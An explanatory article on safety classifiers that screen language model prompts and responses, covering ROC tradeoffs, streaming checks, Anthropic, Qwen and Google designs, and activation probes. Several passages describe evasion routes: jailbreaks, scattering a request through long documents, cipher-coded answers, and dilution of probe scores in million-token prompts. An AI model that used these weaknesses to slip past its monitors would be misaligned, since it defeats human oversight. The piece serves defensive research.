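# Input and output safeguards for language model services, and how ROC curves are used to compare them

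## What a safeguard does and how its errors are counted

A safeguard for a language model service is a program that screens the text going into the model, the text coming out of it, or both. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run safeguards around their large language models (programs that write text by predicting what comes next) because the models can give detailed help with dangerous subjects such as chemical weapons and hacking. Most of these safeguards are classifiers, which are machine-learning models that sort text into categories, in the simplest case harmful and benign.

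A classifier misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones, and a company can usually reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. The receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots this tradeoff, and researchers use it to compare safeguards. The curve is easy to misread without knowing what information the classifier received and what counted as a mistake.

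### One request, from prompt to delivery

Suppose a user asks a chat service, "Which household cleaning products should I never mix?" That message is the prompt, but the model usually reads other text too, such as earlier turns of the conversation, attached files and search results. The safeguard may also read all of it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, the checks cover memory, files and web search results as well as the latest message, so a user can trigger one with text that somebody else wrote.

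The input check comes first. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a service that sends the prompt to the model and the classifier at the same time. The classifier's label then determines whether the surrounding software interrupts the conversation. *PGuard* (2026) presents a classifier that uses the computation the model already performs to process the prompt, so its result is ready before the response begins.

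If the prompt passes, the model writes its response one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each new one depends on everything before it. Most chat services stream the response, which means they show the tokens as they appear. Users like streaming because they can start reading at once.

Streaming makes the output check harder than the input check. Kavumba, Wataoka and Huy H. (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that an input classifier receives the whole text, while a classifier on a streamed response has to decide from part of it. An answer that opens by naming two cleaning products and the gas they give off could continue as a warning or as a set of instructions. Designs also differ in how often they score the response. Qwen3Guard's streaming version scores every token as it arrives. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues,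 2026) scores tokens in batches.

In the last step, the service delivers the text to the user. It can send each token immediately and stop if the classifier flags the output, but the user keeps whatever has already arrived. Alternatively, it can hold text back until the classifier has passed it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) gives the example of SentGuard, which collects roughly a sentence at a time and releases only the pieces its classifier has verified. The user waits slightly longer but sees less text that should have been blocked.

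An output safeguard depends on the service to stop sending a response once the classifier flags it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic paid outsiders to break its safeguards. One report looked like a complete success for the attacker, but a software error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

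### Refusals inside the model and checks around it

The model can also refuse a request itself. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, lists the usual ways developers try to achieve this: training the model on human preferences, training it to imitate harmless behaviour, and removing harmful material from its training data. These methods are applied before any user makes a request, whereas a safeguard acts at the time of the request and doesn't change the model.

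OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page distinguishes between training and outside checks for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. Separately, it runs classifiers that check the traffic for suspicious activity. Researchers often call such outside checks guardrails, but they use the word loosely. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), also counts policies and system messages (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation) as guardrails.

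It can be hard to tell from outside a service whether the model or a safeguard refused a request. Anthropic's developer documentation distinguishes a refusal by a streaming classifier, which returns a special stop code, from a refusal by the model, which returns ordinary text. But Anthropic's billing guide for another model, Fable 5, says both kinds return the same stop code, with a further field to identify the classifier responsible. Anyone who counts a service's refusals is probably measuring the model and the safeguard together. The error rates defined below are for the safeguard alone.

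The second layer is needed mainly because of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give content that its developer wants it to withhold. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), adds in its glossary that the attack comes from the system's primary user, which separates it from instructions that a third party plants in, say, a web page the model will read. The most worrying jailbreaks are the reusable ones, because a person trying to carry out a long technical process needs many good answers. Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it reliably works on the vast majority of queries in some domain.

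Trained refusals do poorly against jailbreaks. In an automated evaluation with prompts about chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues found that the model refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them. Anthropic both built the classifiers and ran the test, and a fixed set of automated attempts is easier to block than a patient human attacker. Still, the gap is large enough to support adding some check outside the model, even if the exact figures are off.

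### Why services screen both sides

It would be cheaper to check only the prompt, or only the response. The trouble is that each can look harmless without the other.

An attacker can break a forbidden request into innocuous pieces, scatter them through a long document and ask the model to put them back together. The document then appears harmless to the input classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks often become detectable once the model begins to respond, because the response reassembles the pieces.

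A prompt can also set up a code in which ordinary words stand for dangerous ones, and the model then answers in that code. The response looks like a riddle or a passage about food. The user knows the code and understands the harmful meaning, but a classifier that checks only the response misses it. Some services therefore use an exchange classifier, which checks the response together with its prompt.

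Cunningham and colleagues report that disguises of this kind tend to make the model's answers worse, though how much worse varies widely between disguises, and they expect attackers to find ones that do less harm to the answers. A service therefore has good reason to check both prompts and responses, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do with a separate classifier for each.

Checking the output also helps innocent users. The question about cleaning products looks like the first step toward something harmful, but a sensible answer to it is plainly a list of warnings. A service that checks outputs can therefore screen prompts less strictly.

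### What can follow a flag

When a classifier flags a text, the service has to do something, and blocking is only one of the options.

- The service can block the request, so that the user gets no answer. Anthropic does this when somebody tries to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 or Opus 5.5.
- It can stop the response partway through. On Anthropic's developer platform the customer still pays for the tokens that arrived before the cut.
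- It can escalate the text to another classifier. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a cheap classifier read everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a more expensive one. OpenAI runs an additional automated check on some GPT-5.6 requests about cybersecurity or biology, after which the response either continues or gives way to the notice "This content can't be shown".
- It can hand the request to a weaker model. OpenAI routed high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, and Anthropic sends some requests for offensive hacking work from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's users see a notice when this happens, and those who turn the switching off get a paused conversation in its place.
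- It can record the flag for review. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* page warns that the company may temporarily limit access to certain models while it reviews an account's activity.

A service can combine these. OpenAI's help page also explains that a high volume of risky-looking requests can bring extra checks on every request from the account for a while, including those unrelated to hacking or biology. It adds that a notice does not by itself mean the user has broken the rules. In general, a classifier's flag should be treated as a reason to act, and how drastic the action should be is a separate decision.

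The harm from a mistaken flag therefore depends on what the service does next. An innocent user may lose only a few seconds if the flag leads to a second check, but a toxicologist whose question is blocked gets no answer. Two companies could run the same classifier with the same error rates and give their customers very different experiences.

### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

The classifier gives each text a score, and a higher score means that the text is more likely to be harmful. Scores often run from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of harm. Only the order of the scores matters here. The company picks a threshold, and the service flags any text that scores above it.

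To test a classifier, testers run it on texts that people have already labelled as harmful or benign and count how many of each it flags. In a made-up test with 100 harmful prompts and 1,000 benign ones, the classifier flags 90 of the harmful prompts and 10 of the benign ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
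| Benign prompts | 10 (false positives) | 990 (true negatives) | 1,000 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

"Positive" here means flagged, which can be confusing because a positive result is bad for the user. Three rates can be calculated from the table.

The true positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. It uses only the first row, so here it is 90 / 100 = 90%. The remaining 10% is the miss rate.

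The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign texts that the classifier flags. It uses only the second row: 10 / 1,000 = 1%.

Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. It uses the first column: 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%.

In this example, precision and TPR are both 90% by coincidence. A security team wants to know the TPR, which is the share of harmful texts that the safeguard catches. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are actually harmful, which matters to whoever has to read through the flags. Precision also depends on the mix of texts in the test, and would be much lower in live traffic, where harmful prompts are rare.

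Accuracy, the share of all texts that the classifier gets right, is a poor measure here. In the table it is 1,080 out of 1,100, or about 98%. But a safeguard that never flagged anything would miss every harmful prompt and still score about 91%, because it would get all 1,000 benign prompts right.

Streamed responses need one more convention, because the classifier scores them at many positions. A response counts as flagged if its highest score exceeds the threshold, since the service cannot undo its decision once it has stopped a response. This rule is reasonable, but it means that catching a harmful response in its last sentence adds as much to the TPR as catching it in its first, even if the user has already read nearly all of it.

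Each threshold produces an FPR and a TPR, and this pair is called an operating point. The classifier in the table has an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 90% at one threshold, and the company can change the threshold without retraining the classifier.

Suppose the threshold was 0.8, and the company lowers it to 0.6 to catch more of the ten harmful prompts it missed. The classifier now also flags every prompt with a score between 0.6 and 0.8, whether harmful or benign. If 6 harmful prompts and 40 benign ones are in that range, the classifier now flags 96 of the 100 harmful prompts and 50 of the 1,000 benign ones. TPR rises from 90% to 96% and FPR from 1% to 5%, while precision drops to 96 / 146, or about 66%.

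*ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) gives the general rule that lowering the threshold raises both rates. If the question about cleaning products scored 0.7, the classifier let it through under the old threshold but flags it under the new one. A rate can stay the same if no text of the kind it measures scores between the old and new thresholds, but neither rate can fall. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect on both. Changing the threshold therefore can't catch more harmful prompts while flagging fewer benign ones. To do that, the company needs a classifier that gives the two groups different scores.

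## Separate classifiers that read prompts, responses or both

Many of the classifiers that produce these scores are themselves language models, usually smaller than the model they guard and run alongside it as separate programs. To use one as a classifier, developers have to turn the question of whether a text is harmful into a question about which token comes next.

### How a language model gives a score

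Developers turn a language model into a classifier with a template, a fixed text that contains instructions, a list of forbidden categories and a gap for the conversation. The service inserts the conversation, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token. If the allowed verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe", the probability of "unsafe" is the score.

For the question about cleaning products, the model might give "unsafe" a probability of 0.06 and "safe" a probability of 0.90, with the remaining 0.04 spread over all other tokens. The score is then 0.06. A developer can also divide this score by the total probability of the two labels, which gives 0.06 / 0.96, or about 0.063.

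The service could ignore the probabilities and act on whichever label the model writes. With two labels, this is roughly the same as using a threshold of 0.5, and the company gets a single FPR and TPR that it cannot adjust. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the probability and blocks a response when it reaches a chosen threshold. This requires no extra computation, because the model computes the probability anyway.

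A classifier uses more compute if it reasons before it answers. When Sharma and colleagues tried this as a comparison, the classifiers wrote an average of about 233 tokens of reasoning per prompt and 250 per response, whereas a verdict without reasoning takes one token.

Meta's Llama Guard (2023) is an early example of the template design. Its template holds the conversation and the safety policies, and developers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples. Older classifiers often used BERT, a smaller kind of language model, which Yu and colleagues consider weaker at capturing meaning.

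In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) adapted Llama Guard 3 for Taiwan, where the word 媳婦 commonly means "daughter-in-law", although Mandarin speakers elsewhere often use it for "wife". They kept the model's standard template, including its list of categories, and fine-tuned the model on 16,267 prompts. Its F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision and TPR, rose by 0.289. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, which favours the adapted model. Still, the size of the gain suggests that a list of categories leaves many decisions open, and that the model learns how to make them from its training examples.

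The generative form of Qwen3Guard (2025) uses a template that contains the policy, the conversation and nine categories, such as violence, self-harm and copyright violation. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the model outputs a label and a category and, for a response, whether it was a refusal. The label can be "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". "Controversial" means that the verdict depends on the context or on the service's policy. To find controversial texts, the Qwen team trained models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and looked for texts that the models labelled differently.

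A service can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), which gives the model two operating points even without probabilities. On prompts from a public test set called Aegis, the largest version of the model has an F1 of 0.91 in strict mode and 0.76 in loose mode. On another, ToxicChat, it has 0.69 in strict mode and 0.83 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two sets evidently drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. The Qwen team's headline average of 0.90 over seven English test sets uses the better mode for each set, which favours the model because a real service has to choose its mode before anyone has labelled its traffic.

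### From written rules to training data

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard cover many kinds of harm, while Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, focus on a narrow subject such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues describe how Anthropic built them, starting with a written list of rules called a constitution.

One part of the constitution lists forbidden content, such as producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The much longer "harmless" part lists permitted content, including the chemistry of cooking, school laboratory procedures and the composition of common cleaning products. It also includes planning an assassination and creating a fake ID, because Anthropic wanted this classifier to flag only chemical weapons.

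Anthropic then turns the rules into training examples, using a model it has trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The model writes prompts for every category in the constitution, and both harmful and harmless responses to those prompts. A second model removes any refusals, because a refusal labeled "harmful" would teach the classifier to flag refusals.

Anthropic then augments the examples by making altered copies that keep the same meaning and label. It translates the examples into other languages, paraphrases them, changes the system message, wraps them in known jailbreaks, and combines several of these changes. A question should then get a similar score when an attacker asks it in another language or in a role-play.

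For the prototype that outsiders attacked, Anthropic also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones. It dropped this step for the later chemical weapons classifiers because the supposedly benign training examples from the step were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels unreliable.

Finally, Anthropic adds ordinary prompts and responses, which it collected from contractors rather than users. This data is not enough on its own to teach the classifier what is harmless. Sharma and colleagues trained one version with this data but without the examples written from the permitted categories. Adding those examples back improved jailbreak detection by over 40%.

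Harmless training examples help the classifier catch harmful texts, probably because of how Anthropic sets the threshold. It chooses a threshold that keeps false positives below a limit. If the classifier gives high scores to school chemistry, Anthropic has to raise the threshold, and more harmful texts then fall below it. Early experiments also suggested that finding topics the classifier wrongly flags, adding them to the permitted list and training again could improve it further.

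### Scoring a prompt

The input classifier uses a template like the ones above. Anthropic's template ends with "The dialog was", and the model must complete it with either "harmful" or "not harmful". The next token therefore determines the classification, and fine-tuning trains the model to predict the correct token.

Under the template, the classifier has to flag more than chemical weapons content. It also has to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, and any conversation too garbled to understand. This makes it harder to slip a coded request past the safeguard, but it also means that someone who invents a secret alphabet with the chatbot for fun will be flagged, which counts as a correct decision under the template's rules.

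Anthropic fine-tuned the classifiers from a base model, which is trained to predict text but not yet to behave as an assistant. Classifiers fine-tuned from an assistant model performed worse. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the assistant's earlier training about what is harmful carries over. For example, such a classifier may flag every discussion of explosives, when it should flag only those that involve chemical weapons.

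### Scoring every prefix of a response

Anthropic's output classifier, which scores a response as it arrives, adds a value head to the language model. The value head is a small layer that turns the model's internal state at each token into a number between 0 and 1. This number estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful, given only the part that has arrived so far (the prefix).

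In training, the classifier reads complete responses with known labels. Call the label y, with y = 1 for a harmful response and y = 0 for a harmless one. Let pₜ be the estimate after t tokens, in a response of n tokens. Training reduces this loss:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, pₙ)

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log pₜ if the response is harmful and −log(1 − pₜ) if it is harmless. For a harmful response, a pₜ of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while a pₜ of 0.1 adds 2.3. The next-token loss measures how well the model still predicts the text, and λ sets its weight. Sharma and colleagues include this term as regularisation, to discourage the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely.

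Every prefix has the same label as the whole response, so the classifier has to predict that label from the text so far. The simplest version uses the value head's score at each token as pₜ. But this doesn't match the rule for streamed responses, which uses the highest score.

Suppose a harmless response names two cleaning products and the gas they give off, and then tells the user never to mix them. These are made-up scores at five points in it:

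| Point in the response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at this point | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Highest score so far | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the service stops at the third point, so the user never sees the warning. If training uses the scores in the first row, the five BCE terms add up to about 1.6, because the classifier's low scores at the end reduce the loss. If it uses the second row, they add up to about 3.8, so the loss for the same mistake is more than twice as large.

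The second row is the cumulative maximum. It has a drawback in training. Only the highest-scoring token affects the later terms, so the classifier learns from few tokens at a time and training can become unstable. Anthropic therefore starts with the direct scores and moves over gradually:

pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)

Here sₜ is the value head's score after t tokens. The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training. Sharma and colleagues report that the cumulative maximum improved performance.

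Anthropic's researchers trained prompt and response classifiers with both next-token prediction and a value head. Next-token prediction performed better for prompts and, by a smaller margin, for responses. The researchers suggest that its template lets the model use what it already learned about language, while a value head's weights must be learned from scratch. Anthropic still chose the value head for responses because it made streaming simpler to build, accepting some loss of accuracy in order to show text sooner.

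A classifier can also flag a harmful response too late. To check for this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts and cut off each flagged response at the token where the output classifier's score first crossed the threshold. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, a language model judged that the part before the cut was already harmful. The system failed to block only 3.3% of attempts at all, so late stops add noticeably to its total failures.

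### Where the 23.7% comes from

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the input and output classifiers together add 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model. They took 1,000 real exchanges from Claude.ai, counted the tokens each model would read and write, and multiplied by Anthropic's prices. The classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they guarded.

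The average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average response 607, so about 97% of what the classifiers read is input. Because the two classifiers are the same size, reading the input accounts for nearly all of the extra compute, even with every token of the response scored.

The estimate would be higher for a service that guards a small model with a classifier of the same size. It assumes that the service stores the computation for the template and that the output classifier reads each response once, after it is complete. It measures cost in money, which is a poor guide to how long a user waits.

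### Reading the response together with its prompt

Neither classifier in the 2025 design reads the prompt and response together, so the two can miss harm that depends on both. For example, the response "bleach and ammonia" is a correct warning if the user asked which cleaning products to never mix, but it could poison somebody if the user asked which two to combine for a cleaner bathroom. Both prompts are innocent, so the input classifier should flag neither. The output classifier reads the same three words in both cases and gives them the same score, so any threshold the company chooses will flag both responses or neither.

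If a classifier reads only the prompt or only the response, more training can't supply the information in the other half of the exchange. Attackers exploit this gap by splitting a request into scattered pieces or having the model answer in a private code.

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues proposed an exchange classifier to replace the separate input and output classifiers. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the prompt and the response so far after each new batch of tokens. The service uses prompt caching to store the computation for text the classifier has already read, so a long prompt doesn't have to be processed again for every batch.

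Anthropic made the exchange classifier by giving its existing input classifier the response as well as the prompt, without training a new model. The 2025 template already includes questions about turns from both the user and the assistant, which probably helps explain why this worked. Paid attackers tried to break both systems and found serious weaknesses about half as often per query with the exchange classifier.

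The safeguard needed about 50% more compute with the exchange classifier than with the earlier pair, because a model of Haiku's size now read the responses instead of the small model used in that comparison. Anthropic later reduced the compute needed, partly by putting a classifier that takes less compute in front.

An exchange classifier may also be easier to mislead, because it reads the attacker's prompt along with the response, and the prompt may include claims meant to make the response look harmless. A classifier that reads only the response is less exposed to such claims. Cunningham and colleagues tested the exchange classifier alone for simplicity, but they note that a service could keep an output classifier as a further layer.

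Classifiers developed outside Anthropic commonly read the prompt along with the response. The generative form of Qwen3Guard receives the conversation through its template, and the streaming classifiers SentGuard and StreamGuard score a response together with its prompt.

### How often to check a streamed response

A service that streams its responses must also choose when the classifier scores them. A later score is based on more text, but the user may already have received more of the response.

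| Form of checking | Text available at each check | What the user may have seen before a flag | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Everything | All of it, unless the service holds it back | A long wait if the service holds it back |
| Every token | Everything so far, often ending mid-sentence | All tokens before the flag | One classifier step per token |
| Every sentence, with a buffer | Complete sentences | Only sentences that passed | A wait for the first sentence |
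| Forecast at every token | Everything so far, often ending mid-sentence | All tokens before the flag | Expensive training labels |

The streaming form of Qwen3Guard adds two heads to a language model, one that classifies the prompt and one that classifies each token of the response. Training it requires a label for every token, but people rarely agree on the exact token at which a response turns harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an automatic labelling method. The Qwen team cut each unsafe response after every token and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, another model judged whether the cut-off text was already unsafe by itself. The first token to pass both tests, and every token after it, received the response's unsafe or controversial label.

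The second test is included because language models can turn an innocent opening into something harmful. Without this test, the opening would be labeled as the source of the harm.

The Qwen team's classifier counts a response as flagged only after two flagged tokens in a row, to avoid stopping on one stray score. Scoring partial text lowered F1 by about two points (on a scale of 100) compared with the generative form. In about 86% of test responses, the first flag fell in the sentence that people had marked as the first unsafe one. Detection was harder when the text included the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and the classifier found the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only about 67% of those cases.

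The generative form can also check a response midway, but slowly. In the Qwen team's comparison, it re-read the entire response so far after every 32 new tokens, whereas the streaming form reads each token once. For a 640-token response, the generative form would read 6,720 tokens over 20 readings, more than ten times the length of the response.

SentGuard checks a response one sentence at a time. Yu and colleagues argue that a single token carries too little meaning to classify and that checking only the full response comes too late. SentGuard withholds each sentence until the classifier has approved it, while the guarded model writes the next one.

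The delay from classifier checks was estimated by replaying test responses, which averaged 160 tokens, in 16 pieces. Each check takes 36 milliseconds. If the guarded model pauses for every check, the response finishes 576 milliseconds late. If it keeps writing, the response finishes only 36 milliseconds late at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes faster than the classifier can check, and the delay grows to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures leave out the wait for the first piece. At 20 tokens a second, the user sees nothing for the half second it takes to write the first ten tokens.

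Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely, because each check is a new chance to flag a harmless response by mistake. Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point. When Yu and colleagues ran the generative form of Qwen3Guard after every sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe responses in one of these sets.

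Yu and colleagues built that test set themselves and trained SentGuard on the same kind of data, so the comparison favours SentGuard. But a gap this large suggests that a classifier trained on complete responses performs poorly on partial ones. Their training experiment also supports this. On a test set built by others, adding partial responses to SentGuard's training data raised the share of unsafe responses it caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%.

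It is harder to say whether checking by sentence works better than checking by token. The streaming form of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged fewer safe responses than SentGuard on two of the five sets, but it caught fewer unsafe ones early. Each result is a single operating point, so some of the difference could come from where the developers set the threshold.

**Forecasting.** StreamGuard, by Kavumba and colleagues, also scores every token. Unlike Qwen3Guard's labels, which mark where a response has become unsafe, its scores estimate how harmful the finished response is likely to be. For example, a sentence that begins to introduce bomb-making instructions is not dangerous yet, but most continuations would be.

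To train this, they took a prefix and had four language models write four continuations each. A judge, which was a version of Qwen3Guard, gave each of the 16 finished responses a score from 0 to 1, and the average became the target:

target = (score of continuation 1 + … + score of continuation 16) / 16

If 12 continuations score 1 and the other four score 0, the target is 0.75. The loss is again binary cross-entropy, with this fraction in place of a yes-or-no label. Only the last token of a response gets the yes-or-no label.

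Kavumba and colleagues object to training that gives every prefix of a response the full response's label, as Anthropic's training does, because it labels a word like "The" unsafe whenever it opens a harmful response.

In practice this matters less than it seems. Harmless responses also open with "The", so a classifier that minimises the direct form of Anthropic's loss gives "The" a score equal to the share of responses opening with it that were harmful. That score is also a forecast, at least before the cumulative maximum takes over. The main difference is that Anthropic's classifier learns from one ending per response and StreamGuard from 16, so Anthropic's labels are noisier but take far less work to produce.

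On 813 unsafe responses, the largest StreamGuard model flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence, compared with 89.9% for the streaming form of Qwen3Guard in strict mode. It missed 4.9% entirely, compared with 7.9% for Qwen3Guard. Both had an FPR of about 4.5% on harmless responses that resemble harmful ones. Forecasting therefore seems to help a little. But in 91% of the test responses, the first sentence was already unsafe, so the test provides little evidence about responses that turn harmful later, where a forecast should be most useful.

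The targets also depend on which models write the continuations. If the guarded model tends to refuse halfway through a response, continuations from other models will overstate the danger. How the developers combine the 16 scores also matters. When Kavumba and colleagues used the highest score instead of the average, on-time flags rose to 95.1%, but the FPR on the harmless responses rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

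Most of the computation happens before the classifier goes into service. Labelling every token of a 600-token response would mean generating 9,600 continuations and having the judge score each one. Kavumba and colleagues reduced this work by labelling tokens densely at the start of the response and sparsely after that, and the results barely changed.

In timing tests, the streaming classifiers took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The slowest took about a tenth of the time that a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) needs to write a token, and almost as long as a model with 8 billion parameters needs.

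## Classifiers that reuse the guarded model's own computation

A separate classifier uses most of its compute to reread text that the guarded model has already read. A company that runs its own model can avoid most of this work by training a very small classifier on numbers the model computes as it reads, or by asking the model for a safety verdict while the results of its computation for the conversation are still in memory.

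### From activations to a score

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers for that token, called activations. These depend on the token and everything before it, so the activations for "mix" in "Which household cleaning products should I never mix?" can carry information about the whole question, including the word "never".

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

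s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ + b

Here x₁ to xₖ are the k activations for one token, and training sets the weights w₁ to wₖ and the constant b. Suppose there are only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 0.5, 1 and −2 and a constant of 0.5. Then s = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Real models have thousands of activations per token at each layer.

The number s is a logit, which can take any value. The sigmoid function turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

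σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

For s = −0.5, the sigmoid gives 0.38. It preserves the order of the scores, so a company can set its threshold on either s or the sigmoid's output and flag the same texts.

To train a probe, developers run labelled texts through the model, save the activations and adjust the probe's weights, but not the model's, to reduce binary cross-entropy, the same loss that Anthropic used for its output classifier. A linear probe on one layer has only a few thousand weights, far too few to extract a text's meaning from scratch, so it works only if the model's activations already differ between harmful and harmless texts in a way that a weighted sum can detect. Some probes first pass the activations through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can detect more complicated differences.

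### Combining the scores of many tokens

The probe produces a score for every token, but the service has to make one decision about the prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several ways of turning the token scores into that decision. Their results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model.

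The obvious choice is the mean. If sⱼ is the score of token j in a prompt of n tokens, then:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

An exponential moving average gives more weight to recent tokens. It updates a running value at each token, starting from e₀ = 0:

eⱼ = 0.5 × sⱼ + 0.5 × eⱼ₋₁

The current token gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, the one before that an eighth, and so on. The prompt's score is the highest value of eⱼ in the prompt.

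An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It computes a positive weight aⱼ from the token's activations and takes a weighted average:

score = (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The weight is aⱼ = e^(rⱼ), where rⱼ is a second learned score for how relevant the token is. An attention probe usually has several heads, each with its own learned weights and scores, and adds their results.

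MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, also has several heads, but takes the highest token score from each one and adds these up:

score = (highest score in head 1) + … + (highest score in head H)

The last method, the maximum of rolling means, averages the scores in every run of neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. Google's version uses runs of ten tokens and weights the scores within each run by attention.

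A made-up example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a harmful passage consists of three neighbouring tokens that each score 4, and ordinary tokens score −1. Two harmful prompts, one with ten tokens and the other with 1,000, each have this passage in the middle. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens contains one stray token that scores 4. The attention probe and MultiMax each have one head, and the attention probe gives each high-scoring token 50 times the weight of an ordinary one. The rolling means cover three tokens.

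| Method | Short harmful prompt | Long harmful prompt | Long harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | −0.985 | −0.995 |
| Exponential moving average | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Attention | 3.8 | −0.35 | −0.76 |
| MultiMax | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |

With the mean, the two long prompts differ by only 0.01, and normal variation between prompts would far exceed that. MultiMax gives all three prompts the same score, so any threshold that flags the two harmful prompts also flags the harmless one. Rolling means leave the widest gap between harmful and harmless prompts here, because the harmful tokens are next to each other and the harmless prompt's one high-scoring token is alone.

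### Google's test on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes screen only prompts, and only for requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to classify because they can closely resemble requests for help defending a system, and both resemble ordinary programming requests.

The training data included short attack requests, conversations that become malicious over several turns, and benign prompts. Some of the benign prompts were "hard negatives", harmless security questions that look like attacks, such as how a famous data breach worked.

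The researchers deliberately made the test prompts different from the training prompts. For example, they took ordinary training prompts from one Google product and test prompts from another. They set each probe's threshold on a separate validation set, whose ordinary prompts were unrelated to coding, then tested on ordinary prompts that were all about coding.

The biggest difference was length. The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long test prompts, the researchers padded a request with code from public repositories until the prompt approached Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They put the harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The training and validation sets contained no prompts like these, except that the researchers also trained one attention probe on long prompts for comparison.

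| Classifier | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Weighted error over all test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 13.55% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 7.76% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
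| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier | 0.7% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

The mean probe missed nearly every long attack, for the reason shown in the made-up example. A harmful request of 50 tokens makes up about 0.006% of a 900,000-token prompt, so almost any score it gets has little effect on the average.

In Kramár and colleagues' main results, the attention probe flagged none of the long benign prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks. This is puzzling because they write that attention weighting over-flags long prompts, and they designed MultiMax to fix that. Over-flagging is plausible, since the exponential lets a few tokens dominate the average, and a prompt with a million tokens has many chances to contain a harmless one with both a high weight and a high score.

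Dilution by ordinary tokens explains those results better. If each of ten harmful tokens gets 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the ten together have about 97% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but about 3% in a prompt of 900,000. Training an attention probe on short prompts does not require it to learn weights extreme enough for long ones.

Methods that use a maximum do over-flag. A probe trained with attention and switched to MultiMax for the test flagged 44% of the long benign prompts. This is probably because the threshold came from short prompts, and even in harmless text the highest of 900,000 scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few hundred.

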